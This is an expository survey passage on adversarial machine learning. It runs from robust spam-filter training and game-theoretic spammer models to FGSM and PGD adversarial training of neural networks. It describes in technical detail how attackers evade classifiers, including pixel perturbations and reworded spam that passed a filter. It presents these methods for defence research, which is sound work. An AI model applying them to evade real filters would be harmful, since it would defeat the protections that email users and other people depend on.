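### Spam and digits with features missing

Globerson and Roweis tested the method on two spam collections. Spambase has 4,601 emails, 39.4% of them spam, described by 57 features. The other collection has 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, 40% of them spam, described by 185 terms. They trained on only 50 emails, used 200 to choose settings and tested on 300. On Spambase, the robust classifier made fewer errors than an SVM even when they deleted no features. On the mailbox, it did better up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, neither method did better than giving every email the more common label.

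For images, they used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They chose twelve pairs of digits that an SVM found hard to tell apart, trained on 50 examples of each digit, and deleted up to 150 pixels from the test images. The robust classifier's error rate rose more slowly than the SVM's.

In all these tests they deleted features at random, so the results show resistance to accidental loss, not to an attacker. They also chose K by trying several values on data with the same random deletions. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing, the best K was 25. One would expect it to be below 50, because random deletions do less damage than chosen ones. In their pictures of chosen deletions, a five looked much like a three after the opponent removed 50 pixels. A permitted set that is too large can therefore include images whose original label is no longer clearly right.

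The *Dataset Shift* chapter reports a larger spam test, with 4,000 training emails from one inbox, 7,500 test emails from three others and a vocabulary of 206,908 words. The robust classifier, with K = 14, labeled 86.63% of the test emails correctly, compared with 77.20% for the SVM. It did better on the new inboxes because it relied less on any one word. Nobody had altered the test emails, so this again was not a test against spammers.

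### Finding the worst change at every step

A quadratic program for a vocabulary of that size would have been too large for standard software. The chapter used a method that repeatedly finds the worst deletions for the current weights and computes the slope of the loss there. In 2007, Teo, Globerson and colleagues, in *Convex Learning with Invariances*, extended this to any set of changes for which a program can find the worst one. For a binary linear classifier, the simplest version works as follows:

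1. For the current weights, find the permitted change to a training example that raises its loss most.
2. Treat the altered example as fixed and compute how its loss changes with the weights.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, and search again with the new weights.

The second step holds the worst change fixed, even though it depends on the weights. This is valid because the worst-case loss is the maximum of many functions, one per permitted change, and its slope at any point is the slope of whichever function is highest there. If several tie, any of their slopes will work. With a linear classifier, each of these functions is convex in the weights, and so is their maximum, so the procedure can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Neural network training later used the same alternation, but without this guarantee.

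Teo and colleagues gave "V1agra" for "Viagra" as an example of a change that should not affect a spam filter's decision. They also noted that such changes must stay small, since rotating a 6 far enough makes it a 9. In their spam experiment, the opponent could multiply the counts of up to K words by a factor within a fixed range, such as 0.5 to 1.5. A range of 0 to 1 includes deletion, since a factor of 0 removes the word. According to the later chapter, the scaling version performed better than both the deletion version and the plain SVM. Scaling cannot add a word that the message lacks, because multiplying a count of zero still gives zero. Adding words was the attack that got all 481 spam messages past naive Bayes in the 2004 experiments.

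For digits, Teo and colleagues allowed 20 changes, including shifts of one or two pixels and rotations of 10 degrees. They compared their method with adding every altered copy to the training set in advance. Both methods made far fewer errors than an ordinary SVM, but the classifier trained on the worst changes needed about half as many stored examples to define its boundary.

### Features that are harder to delete

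Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, gave each feature a value and let the opponent delete any set of features whose values added up to no more than a limit N. These values resemble the unequal attack costs of the 2004 model, and they bring back the difficulty of the knapsack problem. They avoided this difficulty by letting the opponent delete a fraction of a feature, which turned training into a linear program of manageable size. The solution is exact if every value is 0 or 1 and N is a whole number, and they proved a bound on the error for other cases. They also developed a faster method based on the Perceptron, an early algorithm that corrects its weights after mistakes.

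Dekel and Shamir set a maximum size for every weight instead of penalizing the squared weights. To show why, they took 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features, flipped a fifth of the labels at random, and then added two features that were exact copies of the resulting label. An SVM put nearly all its weight on the copies, and when both were deleted, its error rate rose to 47.7%, almost as bad as guessing. Their classifier, trained against an adversary with a budget just large enough to delete both copies, had an error rate of 22%, close to the best possible.

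They also tested against a deliberate opponent that removed the most valuable features from each test example until its budget ran out. Both of their methods made fewer errors than an SVM on spam and on digits. In a longer journal version, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) found no difference between their approach and the method of Teo and colleagues on spam, but their approach had clearly lower error rates on digits, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information.

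The digit results depend on the values assigned to the pixels. Dekel and colleagues gave informative pixels higher values, which let the adversary delete fewer of them. When all pixels had the same value, deleting even a small number ruined every classifier they tried. They expected a robust spam filter to need replacing less often, but not to last forever, because spammers could corrupt its features one by one.

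### A limit on every coordinate

Deletion is a natural model for words, but images and other numerical data call for small changes to many features. Suppose an attacker can add $\delta_j$ to each feature, with $|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon$. The new margin is

$$y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = y\,w\cdot x + \sum_j y\,w_j\delta_j$$

Each term in the last sum is at least $-\varepsilon|w_j|$, and the attacker reaches that minimum by setting $\delta_j = -\varepsilon\,y\,\text{sign}(w_j)$. The limits apply to each feature separately, so the attacker can do this for all of them at once. The worst-case margin is therefore

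$$\min_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For a linear model this formula solves the inner maximization exactly, with no search. El Ghaoui's 2002 slides already contained a version of it, in which a box of uncertainty around each data point led to a penalty on $\|w\|_1$.

The reduction grows with the number of features. If each of 784 pixels has a weight of 0.02 in absolute value, then $\|w\|_1$ is 15.68, and changing every pixel by at most 0.1 can lower the margin by 1.57.

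Other limits give other measures of the weights, known as dual norms. The table uses the weights 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a message with all three features equal to 1, and ε = 0.6. The margin before the attack is 2.0.

| What the attacker must keep within ε | What ε multiplies | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|
| The change to each feature | Sum of absolute weights, 2.0 | 0.80 |
| The straight-line distance moved | Square root of the sum of squared weights, 1.33 | 1.20 |
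| The sum of all the absolute changes | Largest absolute weight, 1.2 | 1.28 |

If a linear boundary can separate the training data perfectly, we can find the one that tolerates the largest ε by minimizing the size of the weights, measured in the matching dual norm, while keeping every example's margin at least 1. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) uses this equivalence to apply results about small-weight classifiers to robust ones.

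### What an ordinary penalty on the weights protects against

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008), proved a related result for data that no linear boundary separates perfectly. In their version the attacker has a single budget $c$ to divide among all $m$ training examples. Let $b$ be a constant added to the classifier's score, and let $\|\cdot\|^*$ be the dual of the norm that measures the weights. The theorem states that these two problems are equivalent:

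$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^*\le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^m\big[1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big]_+$$

$$\min_{w,b}\ c\|w\| + \sum_{i=1}^m\big[1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big]_+$$

The second problem is ordinary SVM training, with a penalty on the weights and no attacker. The penalty that engineers used to prevent overfitting is therefore also exactly what protects against this attacker.

Each unit of budget used on an example lowers its margin by at most $\|w\|$, so the whole budget can raise the total loss by at most $c\|w\|$. The attacker reaches this maximum by using the whole budget on one example that is misclassified or exactly on the boundary, because its loss rises from the first unit. Since no boundary separates the data, every classifier has at least one such example. With separable data, all the examples might have margins above 1, and the attacker would then have to use part of the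 budget before causing any loss.

A separate budget of ε for each example gives a different objective:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^m\big[1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|\big]_+$$

The penalty is now inside the brackets, so it has no effect on examples whose margins stay at or above 1 after the change. For example, if three messages have margins of 2.0, 0.5 and −0.2 and the weights have a norm of 1, the losses are 0, 0.5 and 1.2, for a total of 1.7. A budget of 0.1 per message raises the total to 1.9, because it adds 0.1 to the second and third losses but leaves the first message with a margin of 1.9 and no loss. A shared budget of 0.3 raises the total to 2.0, because the attacker can use all of it on the third message.

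A separate budget for each message describes email better, since altering one spam message doesn't reduce a spammer's ability to alter the next. The theorem therefore does not show that an ordinary SVM is the best defence against an attacker who can change every message by up to ε. Similar equivalences were already familiar outside classification. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) dates the first ones to more than a decade earlier, and notes that most previous robust classifiers had kept a penalty on the weights and changed the loss, as Globerson and Roweis did. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015), which applies robust optimization to neural networks, cited the SVM result as a precedent.

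In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) tested whether the choice of norm matters under a deliberate attack. A limit on the sum of the changes represents a spammer who wants to change as few words as possible, and the matching penalty is on the classifier's largest weight. They trained SVMs with different penalties on samples from about 75,000 emails, using 200 words as features. The simulated attacker knew each classifier completely and altered only the spam. As the number of changed words grew, the SVM with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly. This penalty spreads the weight over many words, much like Dekel and Shamir's limit on each weight, so the spammer has to change more of them.

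## When the attacker's best response is the worst case

Dalvi and colleagues built their filter by predicting what spammers would find profitable, while the designers of robust classifiers assumed only a limit on what an attacker could change. Brückner and Scheffer connected the two approaches in 2011 with a game in which the email provider and the sender each have their own objectives. If the sender's only aim is to make the filter fail, and the sender can make any change within a fixed limit without penalty, the game becomes worst-case training.

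### Three games with the same players

The provider chooses the filter's weights $w$, and the sender chooses altered messages $x'$. The provider's cost is $J_F(w,x')$, and the sender's best response to $w$ is $B(w)$. The three games differ only in which filter the sender responds to.

| Game | What the provider's weights minimize |
|---|---|
| Replying to an attack on the old filter $w_0$ | $J_F(w, B(w_0))$ |
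| Moving simultaneously | $J_F(w, B(w^*))$, where the minimum is at $w^*$ itself |
| Committing first | $J_F(w, B(w))$ |

The first row is the 2004 method, which prepares the new filter only for disguises aimed at $w_0$. The second row is a Nash equilibrium, in which a provider considering other weights assumes the disguises would stay the same. The third row is a Stackelberg game, in which the provider expects the disguises to change with the weights.

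The simultaneous game gives clear advice only if it has a single equilibrium. Brückner and Scheffer, in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, proved that this holds under four conditions:

- Both sides' losses are smooth and convex.
- On any given message, one side's loss rises with the filter's score while the other's falls.
- Both sides pay a strictly convex penalty, such as the squared size of the weights or of the changes.
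- Both sides choose from bounded convex sets that include their edges.

In their spam model, the sender could raise or lower each word count by up to half but could not alter legitimate mail. Brückner and colleagues later derived simultaneous-move versions of logistic regression and the SVM.

These conditions fail if the sender's loss is the negative of the provider's, because the two can't both be convex unless they are linear. There may then be no unique equilibrium. If there is one, it solves a min-max problem over the provider's objective minus the sender's penalty for the changes.

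### How a sender replies to a known filter

In the 2011 game, the provider commits first. A function $\varphi$ turns each message into a list of numbers, and the filter blocks a message if its score, $w\cdot\varphi(x)$, is positive. As before, $y$ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The two sides' costs over $n$ training messages are

$$J_F(w,x') = \sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,\ell_F\big(w\cdot\varphi(x_i'),y_i\big) + \frac{\rho_F}{2}\|w\|^2$$

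$$J_S(w,x') = \sum_{i=1}^n b_i\,\ell_S\big(w\cdot\varphi(x_i'),y_i\big) + \frac{\rho_S}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|\varphi(x_i')-\varphi(x_i)\|^2$$

Here $\ell_F$ and $\ell_S$ are the provider's and the sender's losses on a message, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the importance that each side gives it. The constant $\rho_F$ sets the penalty on large weights, and $\rho_S$ sets the price of changing a message. "The sender" stands for everyone who sends mail, including people with no bad intentions. The provider solves

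$$\min_w\ \max_{x'\in B(w)} J_F(w,x') \qquad\text{where}\quad B(w)=\arg\min_{x'} J_S(w,x')$$

This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimization problem has another inside it as a constraint. The maximum matters only when several replies are equally good for the sender, in which case the provider plans for the most harmful one.

Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer made this one manageable by assuming that the sender can produce any list of feature values and that $\ell_S$ is smooth and convex. Let $u$ be the features of message $i$ after the change. At the sender's best choice, the gradient of the sender's cost with respect to $u$ is zero:

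$$b_i\,\ell_S'(w\cdot u,y_i)\,w + \frac{\rho_S}{n}\big(u-\varphi(x_i)\big) = 0$$

Solving for $u$ gives

$$u = \varphi(x_i)+\tau_i w, \qquad \tau_i = -\frac{n\,b_i}{\rho_S}\,\ell_S'(w\cdot u,y_i)$$

where $\ell_S'$ is the rate at which the sender's loss rises with the score. The best disguise moves the message along the direction of $w$, because moving in any other direction would cost the sender something without changing the score. The new score is $w\cdot\varphi(x_i)+\tau_i\|w\|^2$. The provider can now minimize over $w$ and the numbers $\tau_i$ together, and standard software finds a local solution.

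Suppose a spam message has the features (1, 1) and the filter's weights are (2, 1), so the score is 3. All messages matter equally to the sender ($b_i=1/n$), and $\rho_S$ is 5. If the sender's loss is the score, $\tau$ is −0.2. The message moves to (0.6, 0.8) and its score falls to 2. The sender gains 1 from the lower score and incurs a penalty of 0.5 for the change. Moving the message further would increase the penalty by more than it lowered the score.

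With this linear loss for the sender and a hinge loss for the provider, the best filter is an SVM with uneven margins, an existing method. In the example, spam has to score at least 2 before the change to still score at least 1 afterwards. Legitimate mail only has to score 0 or less, because its senders are also assumed to lower their scores by 1.

The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{s})$ for a score $s$, is a more realistic choice. It rises steeply when the score is high and hardly at all when the score is low. In the example, the spam message's score would fall from 3 to about 2.11, but a legitimate message's score of −3 would fall only to about −3.05. The legitimate sender has little to gain because the message already gets through. Brückner and Scheffer found the same pattern in their experiments. At one setting of $\rho_S$, the simulated sender added 7.1 words to the average spam message and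 deleted 8.7, but left legitimate mail alone. When they penalized changes much less, the sender added or deleted about 32 words per spam message and 3 per legitimate one.

Li and Vorobeychik object to the assumption that features can take any value. Spam filters often record only whether a word is present, so each feature is either 0 or 1.

### From two objectives to one

The bilevel problem turns into a min-max problem in four steps.

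1. Let the sender's loss be the negative of the provider's, $\ell_S=-\ell_F$, and let both sides give each message the same importance, $b_i=a_i$. Minimizing the sender's cost is now the same as maximizing

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[a_i\,\ell_F\big(w\cdot\varphi(x_i'),y_i\big)-\frac{\rho_S}{2n}\|\varphi(x_i')-\varphi(x_i)\|^2\Big]$$

2. Each term involves only one message, so the sender can solve a separate problem for each.
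3. Replace the price of changes with a permitted set $X_i$ for each message. Changes within the set are free, and the sender can't make any others. The sender's problem becomes

$$\max_{x'\in X_i}\ \ell_F\big(w\cdot\varphi(x'),y_i\big)$$

4. The quantity that the sender maximizes is now exactly the loss that the provider suffers, so the inner problem can go straight into the provider's objective:

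$$\min_w\ \sum_{i=1}^n a_i\max_{x'\in X_i}\ell_F\big(w\cdot\varphi(x'),y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_F}{2}\|w\|^2$$

With the hinge loss, this is the problem that Teo and colleagues had solved in 2007.

The third step, which Brückner and Scheffer describe as an equivalent formulation, is equivalent only for one filter at a time, so it changes the game slightly. With a hinge loss, a sender who is penalized for changes moves a misclassified message a distance of $\|w\|/\rho_S$. Doubling the weights doubles this distance, while a fixed limit on the distance would stay the same.

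The first step matters most because it makes the sender want whatever is worst for the provider. Within that step, the opposite losses matter more than the equal importance, because once changes are free, multiplying the sender's loss on a message by 2 or by 10 doesn't affect which change is best for the sender.

The reduction also simplifies training, because the provider can hold the worst change fixed when computing the gradient, as Teo and colleagues did. Brückner and Scheffer used Danskin's theorem to justify this shortcut in the simultaneous game. The shortcut fails when the two sides have separate goals. In the example with the linear loss, if the disguised message is held fixed at (0.6, 0.8), a small increase in the first weight appears to raise the score by 0.6 per unit. The score actually rises by 0.2 per unit, because the sender changes the message more when the weight is larger.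 A provider who commits first has to include that reaction in the gradient.

### A spammer who doesn't care about legitimate mail

Opposite losses imply that the sender wants legitimate mail blocked. Most spammers gain nothing from that.

Suppose a legitimate message has a score of −1 and a hinge loss of 0, and permitted changes can move any score by up to 1.5. The worst change raises the score to 0.5, so the filter blocks the message and the loss is 1.5. A spammer who has no interest in this message and whose objective penalizes any change leaves it alone, and the loss stays at 0. Worst-case training nevertheless adjusts the filter to reduce the loss of 1.5 by pushing the scores of legitimate mail further down, which may let more spam through.

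If changing a message carries no penalty, the bilevel problem gives the same pessimistic answer even for this spammer. All changes to the legitimate message are then equally good for the spammer, and the rule for ties picks the most harmful one. Any penalty, however small, removes the tie. The provider can also avoid the problem by letting the simulated sender alter only spam, as Brückner and Scheffer did in the simultaneous game and Li and Vorobeychik did later.

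For spam, the two approaches are much closer. The spammer wants a low score, and a low score on spam also hurts the provider. If changes within the limit have no downside for the spammer, any spammer who always prefers a lower score will choose the permitted change that is worst for the provider, even if their losses are not exact opposites. So a min-max filter that allows changes only to spam can correctly predict a selfish spammer's behaviour. It becomes too pessimistic when changes have a downside for the spammer, or when the spammer stops caring about the score once the message gets through.

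### Seven filters tested on later mail

Brückner and Scheffer compared seven filters on four collections of email:

| Collection | Emails | Period |
|---|---|---|
| An email service provider | 169,612 | 2007–2010 |
| Public mailing lists, with spam from a trap address | 128,117 | 1999–2006 |
| The authors' own mail | 108,178 | 2005–2010 |
| TREC 2007, a public benchmark | 75,496 | about three months of 2007 |

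They sorted each collection by date and kept the oldest 4,000 emails for training. From these they drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, trained every filter on them, and tested the filters on all the later mail, divided into 20 consecutive batches. They repeated this 20 times with different samples. They measured performance with the F-measure, which combines the share of spam that a filter catches with the share of its blocked messages that are spam. For each batch they ran a paired t-test on every pair of filters and counted each significant difference as a win for the better one. With 20 batches in each of the four collections, each pair was compared 80 times.

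Three of the filters came from the game in which the provider commits first. They differ in the sender's loss, which is linear, logistic or worst-case. The table shows how often each filter won and lost against two of these three filters.

| Filter | Against the logistic version | Against the worst-case version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 6 won, 69 lost | 8 won, 50 lost |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 5 won, 57 lost | 0 won, 29 lost |
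| Worst-case SVM of Teo and colleagues | 18 won, 30 lost | 39 won, 10 lost |
| Simultaneous moves | 14 won, 16 lost | 57 won, 2 lost |
| Committing first, linear | 10 won, 23 lost | 46 won, 17 lost |
| Committing first, worst case | 9 won, 48 lost | – |

The order of moves seems to have made little difference. The simultaneous filter and the logistic version were nearly even, with no significant difference in 50 of the 80 comparisons. The sender's assumed goals appear to matter more, since the worst-case version lost to the logistic version 48 times and won only 9. But the worst-case version still did better than either ordinary filter.

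Pessimism alone can't explain the 48 losses, because the SVM of Teo and colleagues also trains on worst-case changes and beat the worst-case version 39 to 10. The two methods differ in their loss functions, the changes they permit and how they are optimized. The theorem that made the other two versions easy to solve also doesn't cover the worst-case version, whose two loss functions can't both be convex, so training may have found a poor solution. But the SVM of Teo and colleagues lost to the logistic version 30 to 18, so pessimism may account for part of the gap. A clean test would change only the sender's loss function and keep the same solver.

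Cao, Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation*, give some idea of how much the solver can matter. They trained the 2011 model on Ling-Spam, using both their own gradient method and the older type of solver. When both players had a hinge loss, the average accuracy on four spam collections was 75.0% with the new method and 64.6% with the old one. With a logistic-type loss, both reached 72.9%. The two versions also measured the size of a change differently, so the solver may not explain the whole ten-point difference.

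Other experiments suggest that giving the simulated sender too much power does hurt the filter. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, trained filters on the oldest 2,000 emails in a collection spanning 1993 to 2007. They added simulated spam equal to 5% to 25% of the real spam in the training set. The filters with 5% or 7.5% did best on later mail, and the one with 25% did worst in every year except 2003. Up to 2001, their method generally did worse than ordinary logistic regression. It did better later, after spam had had more time to change.

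On TREC 2007, most of the seven filters from 2011 performed about equally well. Brückner and Scheffer attribute this to the short period the corpus covers, since the training and test mail probably came from nearly the same distribution and there was little change to anticipate.

None of the spammers in these collections were responding to the filters under test. The results therefore show which filters worked best as real spam changed over several years, partly for reasons unrelated to filtering, but not which would work best once spammers had studied it. On the provider's mail, the game-based filters had their largest advantage when there were few training emails, and the advantage shrank with more data. They also took considerably longer to train than ordinary filters.

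### The dispute over pessimism

Li and Vorobeychik argue that zero-sum models are too conservative, especially when the provider trains with a surrogate loss such as the hinge loss. Suppose a spam message has a score of 2 and the spammer can lower it by up to 3. A score just below 0 is enough to get the message through, and the hinge loss there is about 1. The change that maximizes the loss lowers the score to −1, where the loss is 2, although the spammer gains nothing by lowering it that far. If the message had started at 3.5, even the largest change would leave it at 0.5, still blocked. The spammer would have no reason to make that change, but worst-case training would still count a loss of 0.5.

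Their alternative is a spammer who, as in the 2004 model, makes the cheapest change that gets a message through, unless that change would exceed a budget. They computed the provider's best filter against this spammer exactly, using features that can only be 0 or 1. In tests against the same kind of spammer, it did significantly better than an ordinary SVM and than the linear and logistic versions of the 2011 game. The test favoured their filter, which they had trained for exactly this attacker. The exact method could handle only dozens of features, but a faster method, which repeatedly added successful attacks to the training data, could handle thousands. The faster method also did well against attackers that behaved differently from those in training, so a provider may not need to guess the spammer's motives very accurately.

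Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues make a related point about meaning in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025). They got the spam message "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it" past a simple filter by rewording it as "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it". A string of meaningless letters fooled the filter even more thoroughly, so an unrestricted simulated spammer would prefer it, but no real spammer could make money from it. They therefore required each altered message to stay similar to the original, on a scale where 1 means that the vectors representing the two messages point in the same direction. The reworded message scored 0.992 and the nonsense 0.735. Of the three minimum scores they tried, the lowest, 0.9, consistently produced the worst filters.

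In neural network training, a surrogate loss can cause the opposite problem and make the simulated attacker too weak. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, shown here with ten classes. One permitted change to the input gives the correct class slightly more than 10% probability and the others about 10% each, so the network still answers correctly, although the loss is about 2.3. Another change gives the correct class slightly less than 50% and a wrong class slightly more, so the network answers incorrectly, although the loss is only about 0.7. An attacker who maximizes the loss therefore chooses the first change, which doesn't cause an error.

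Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximize the lead of the highest-scoring wrong class over the correct one, while the defender still minimizes the usual loss. This makes the game non-zero-sum, even though the attacker still aims only to cause errors. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their method was about as robust as ordinary adversarial training. It also avoided robust overfitting, in which a network becomes less robust on new images as training continues.

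The main argument for worst-case training is that it needs no theory of what the attacker wants. Brückner and Scheffer acknowledge that when a provider has no information about the sender's goals, the min-max solution gives it the lowest guaranteed bound on its costs. They add that if a sender is willing to lose money to do damage, a provider who relied on the Nash equilibrium can end up worse off than if it had used the min-max solution. Rios Insua and colleagues note that the game in which the provider commits first also assumes that both sides have full information.

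However, the guarantee covers only changes within the permitted set, so the provider still has to guess how far spammers will go. A fixed limit is the safer assumption when attackers' motives vary or are unknown. But if the provider can safely assume that spammers want their own mail delivered and don't care what happens to anyone else's, ignoring that knowledge has drawbacks and adds little protection.

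### Faster solutions

Separate goals also make the game harder to compute, which gives the min-max version a practical advantage. Recent work has reduced this advantage for one special case, in which both sides have squared losses and the sender wants the score to be close to a target $z$. If $\gamma$ is the price of changes and $s$ is the original score, the sender's best response gives a new score of

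$$\frac{s+\alpha z}{1+\alpha}, \qquad \alpha=\frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma}$$

This is a weighted average of the original score and the sender's target. With an original score of 3, a target of −1 and α = 1, the new score is 1. Larger weights increase α and bring the new score closer to the target.

A change of variables turns the provider's whole problem into a least-squares problem whose solution must lie on a sphere. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, solve it by alternately solving a system of linear equations and projecting onto the sphere. On synthetic data with 30,000 features, 15,000 examples and mostly zero entries, their method took 0.68 seconds, compared with 342 seconds for an older method that also finds the global optimum. The fastest competitor took 1.35 seconds on that problem, but it was about three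 times as fast as the new method with 90,000 examples. The method works only for linear predictors, and the tests on real data used subjects such as wine quality and insurance, not spam.

For more general games, *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm for Computing Local Stackelberg Equilibria* (2026) describes a solver that succeeded on all 500 of its non-convex test problems. It needed a median of 26 steps, compared with 456 for the closest competitors that also never failed. The solver finds only local equilibria, so a provider using it could still miss a better filter.

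## Inner maximization in neural network training

A program can find the worst deletion against a linear filter just by sorting some numbers. Sorting doesn't work for a neural network, because the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others. So the program has to search for a damaging change, and search again whenever training adjusts the network. Deep learning researchers developed this kind of training between 2013 and 2017, starting from an attempt to understand what networks learn.

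### Small changes that fool a network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a wrong answer. According to *Wild Patterns*, they expected obvious changes to the background or the object's shape. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

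For an image $x$ with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1 and a chosen wrong label $y'$, they solved

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,\|\delta\| + L(\theta, x+\delta, y') \qquad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and $c$ sets how much the size of the change matters. This resembles the 2004 spammer's problem of finding the cheapest disguise that works, with distance as the attack cost. But the distance only measured how much the image had changed, and nobody had to pay for it.

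Szegedy and colleagues also trained on these images. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and continually replaced some with new ones. On MNIST, a small network trained this way misclassified fewer than 1.2% of ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with only a penalty on its weights. They searched for adversarial examples with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization method that needs many gradient computations for each image, so larger experiments were impractical.

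### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed both an explanation and a much faster attack. They blamed the same effect as in linear classifiers, where tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the score. Neural networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Close to an image, therefore,

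$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$$

If each pixel can change by at most ε, the right-hand side is largest when every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method makes a linear approximation of the network and changes the input in the way that would be worst for a linear classifier. It requires computing only one gradient.

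With a limit of 0.25 per pixel on MNIST, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read such digits without difficulty. They then trained on the average of the ordinary loss and the loss after the attack:

$$\tfrac12 L(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12 L\big(\theta,\,x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\,y\big)$$

They recomputed the altered images as the network changed, because the gradient depends on $\theta$. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network was still 81.4% confident, on average, when it was wrong. Adversarial training also lowered a larger network's error rate on ordinary digits from 1.14% to about 0.78%.

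Networks trained on random changes of the same size served as a control. A network trained with noise that added or subtracted 0.25 at each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits. The effects of random changes on the loss mostly cancel out across the pixels, while the attacker's changes all increase it.

### Making the worst case the objective

Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that their training could be seen as minimizing the worst-case error, or as learning to play a game against an adversary. In 2015, two groups made minimizing the worst-case error their explicit objective.

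Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, dropped the ordinary loss and trained only on altered inputs:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le c} L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

They still used a linear approximation for the inner maximization, and the best single step depends on how one measures distance. If the limit applies to each pixel, the best step is the gradient sign step. If it applies to the straight-line distance, the best step moves the image along the gradient. If it applies to the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker makes the entire allowed change to the pixel with the largest gradient.

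On MNIST, with a straight-line limit of 1.5, their strongest attack left an ordinary network with 50.1% accuracy. Goodfellow's training raised this to 90.4%, and theirs to 96.3%. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.5, the figures were 41.0%, 73.4% and 75.0%. But batch normalization, a technique that stabilizes training by rescaling values inside the network, raised the ordinary network's 41.0% to 73.8% without training on attacks. Because batch normalization was not designed as a defence, a gain this large suggests that the attack was weak.

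In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reached nearly the same objective from robust optimization. They noted that finding the exact worst change is intractable in general, so they instead took a single step to raise the loss and then updated the network once. Each update takes two passes through the network instead of one, which roughly doubles training time. They collected 1,203 altered digits that an ordinary network got wrong, and their best retrained network classified 79.96% of them correctly. Its accuracy on ordinary digits also rose slightly, from 99.09% to 99.33%.

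Those altered digits had been made to fool the old network. To attack the new one, they again used the gradient sign method, and the resulting accuracy was implausibly high. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that the reported accuracy was 70% with a limit of 0.7 per pixel. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly 70% of the time. The gradient sign method, which takes only one step, had missed far more damaging changes.

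### Searching in several steps

Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective for the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of images and labels:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the permitted changes, here all those that alter each pixel by at most ε. The min-max problem is the zero-sum version of the game in which the defender commits first, with a neural network in place of the linear filter. If the worst-case loss for an image is close to zero, no permitted change can fool the network on that image, whatever method the attacker uses.

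That guarantee requires the true maximum. To get closer to it, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ moves an image that has left the permitted set to the nearest point in the set. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the projection sets any pixel outside its allowed range to the nearest end of that range. Although the attack is called projected gradient descent, it performs gradient ascent on the loss.

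One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within its permitted set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the permitted set, and repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.
4. Treat the altered images as fixed, compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the network's parameters, and update the parameters to lower it.

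Suppose an image has two pixels, both 0.5, each pixel can change by at most 0.1, and the step size is 0.06. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example starts from the image itself instead of a random point. If the gradient is positive for the first pixel and negative for the second, the first step gives (0.56, 0.44). If the signs stay the same, the next step gives (0.62, 0.38). Both pixels have now moved by 0.12, so the projection resets them to (0.60, 0.40).

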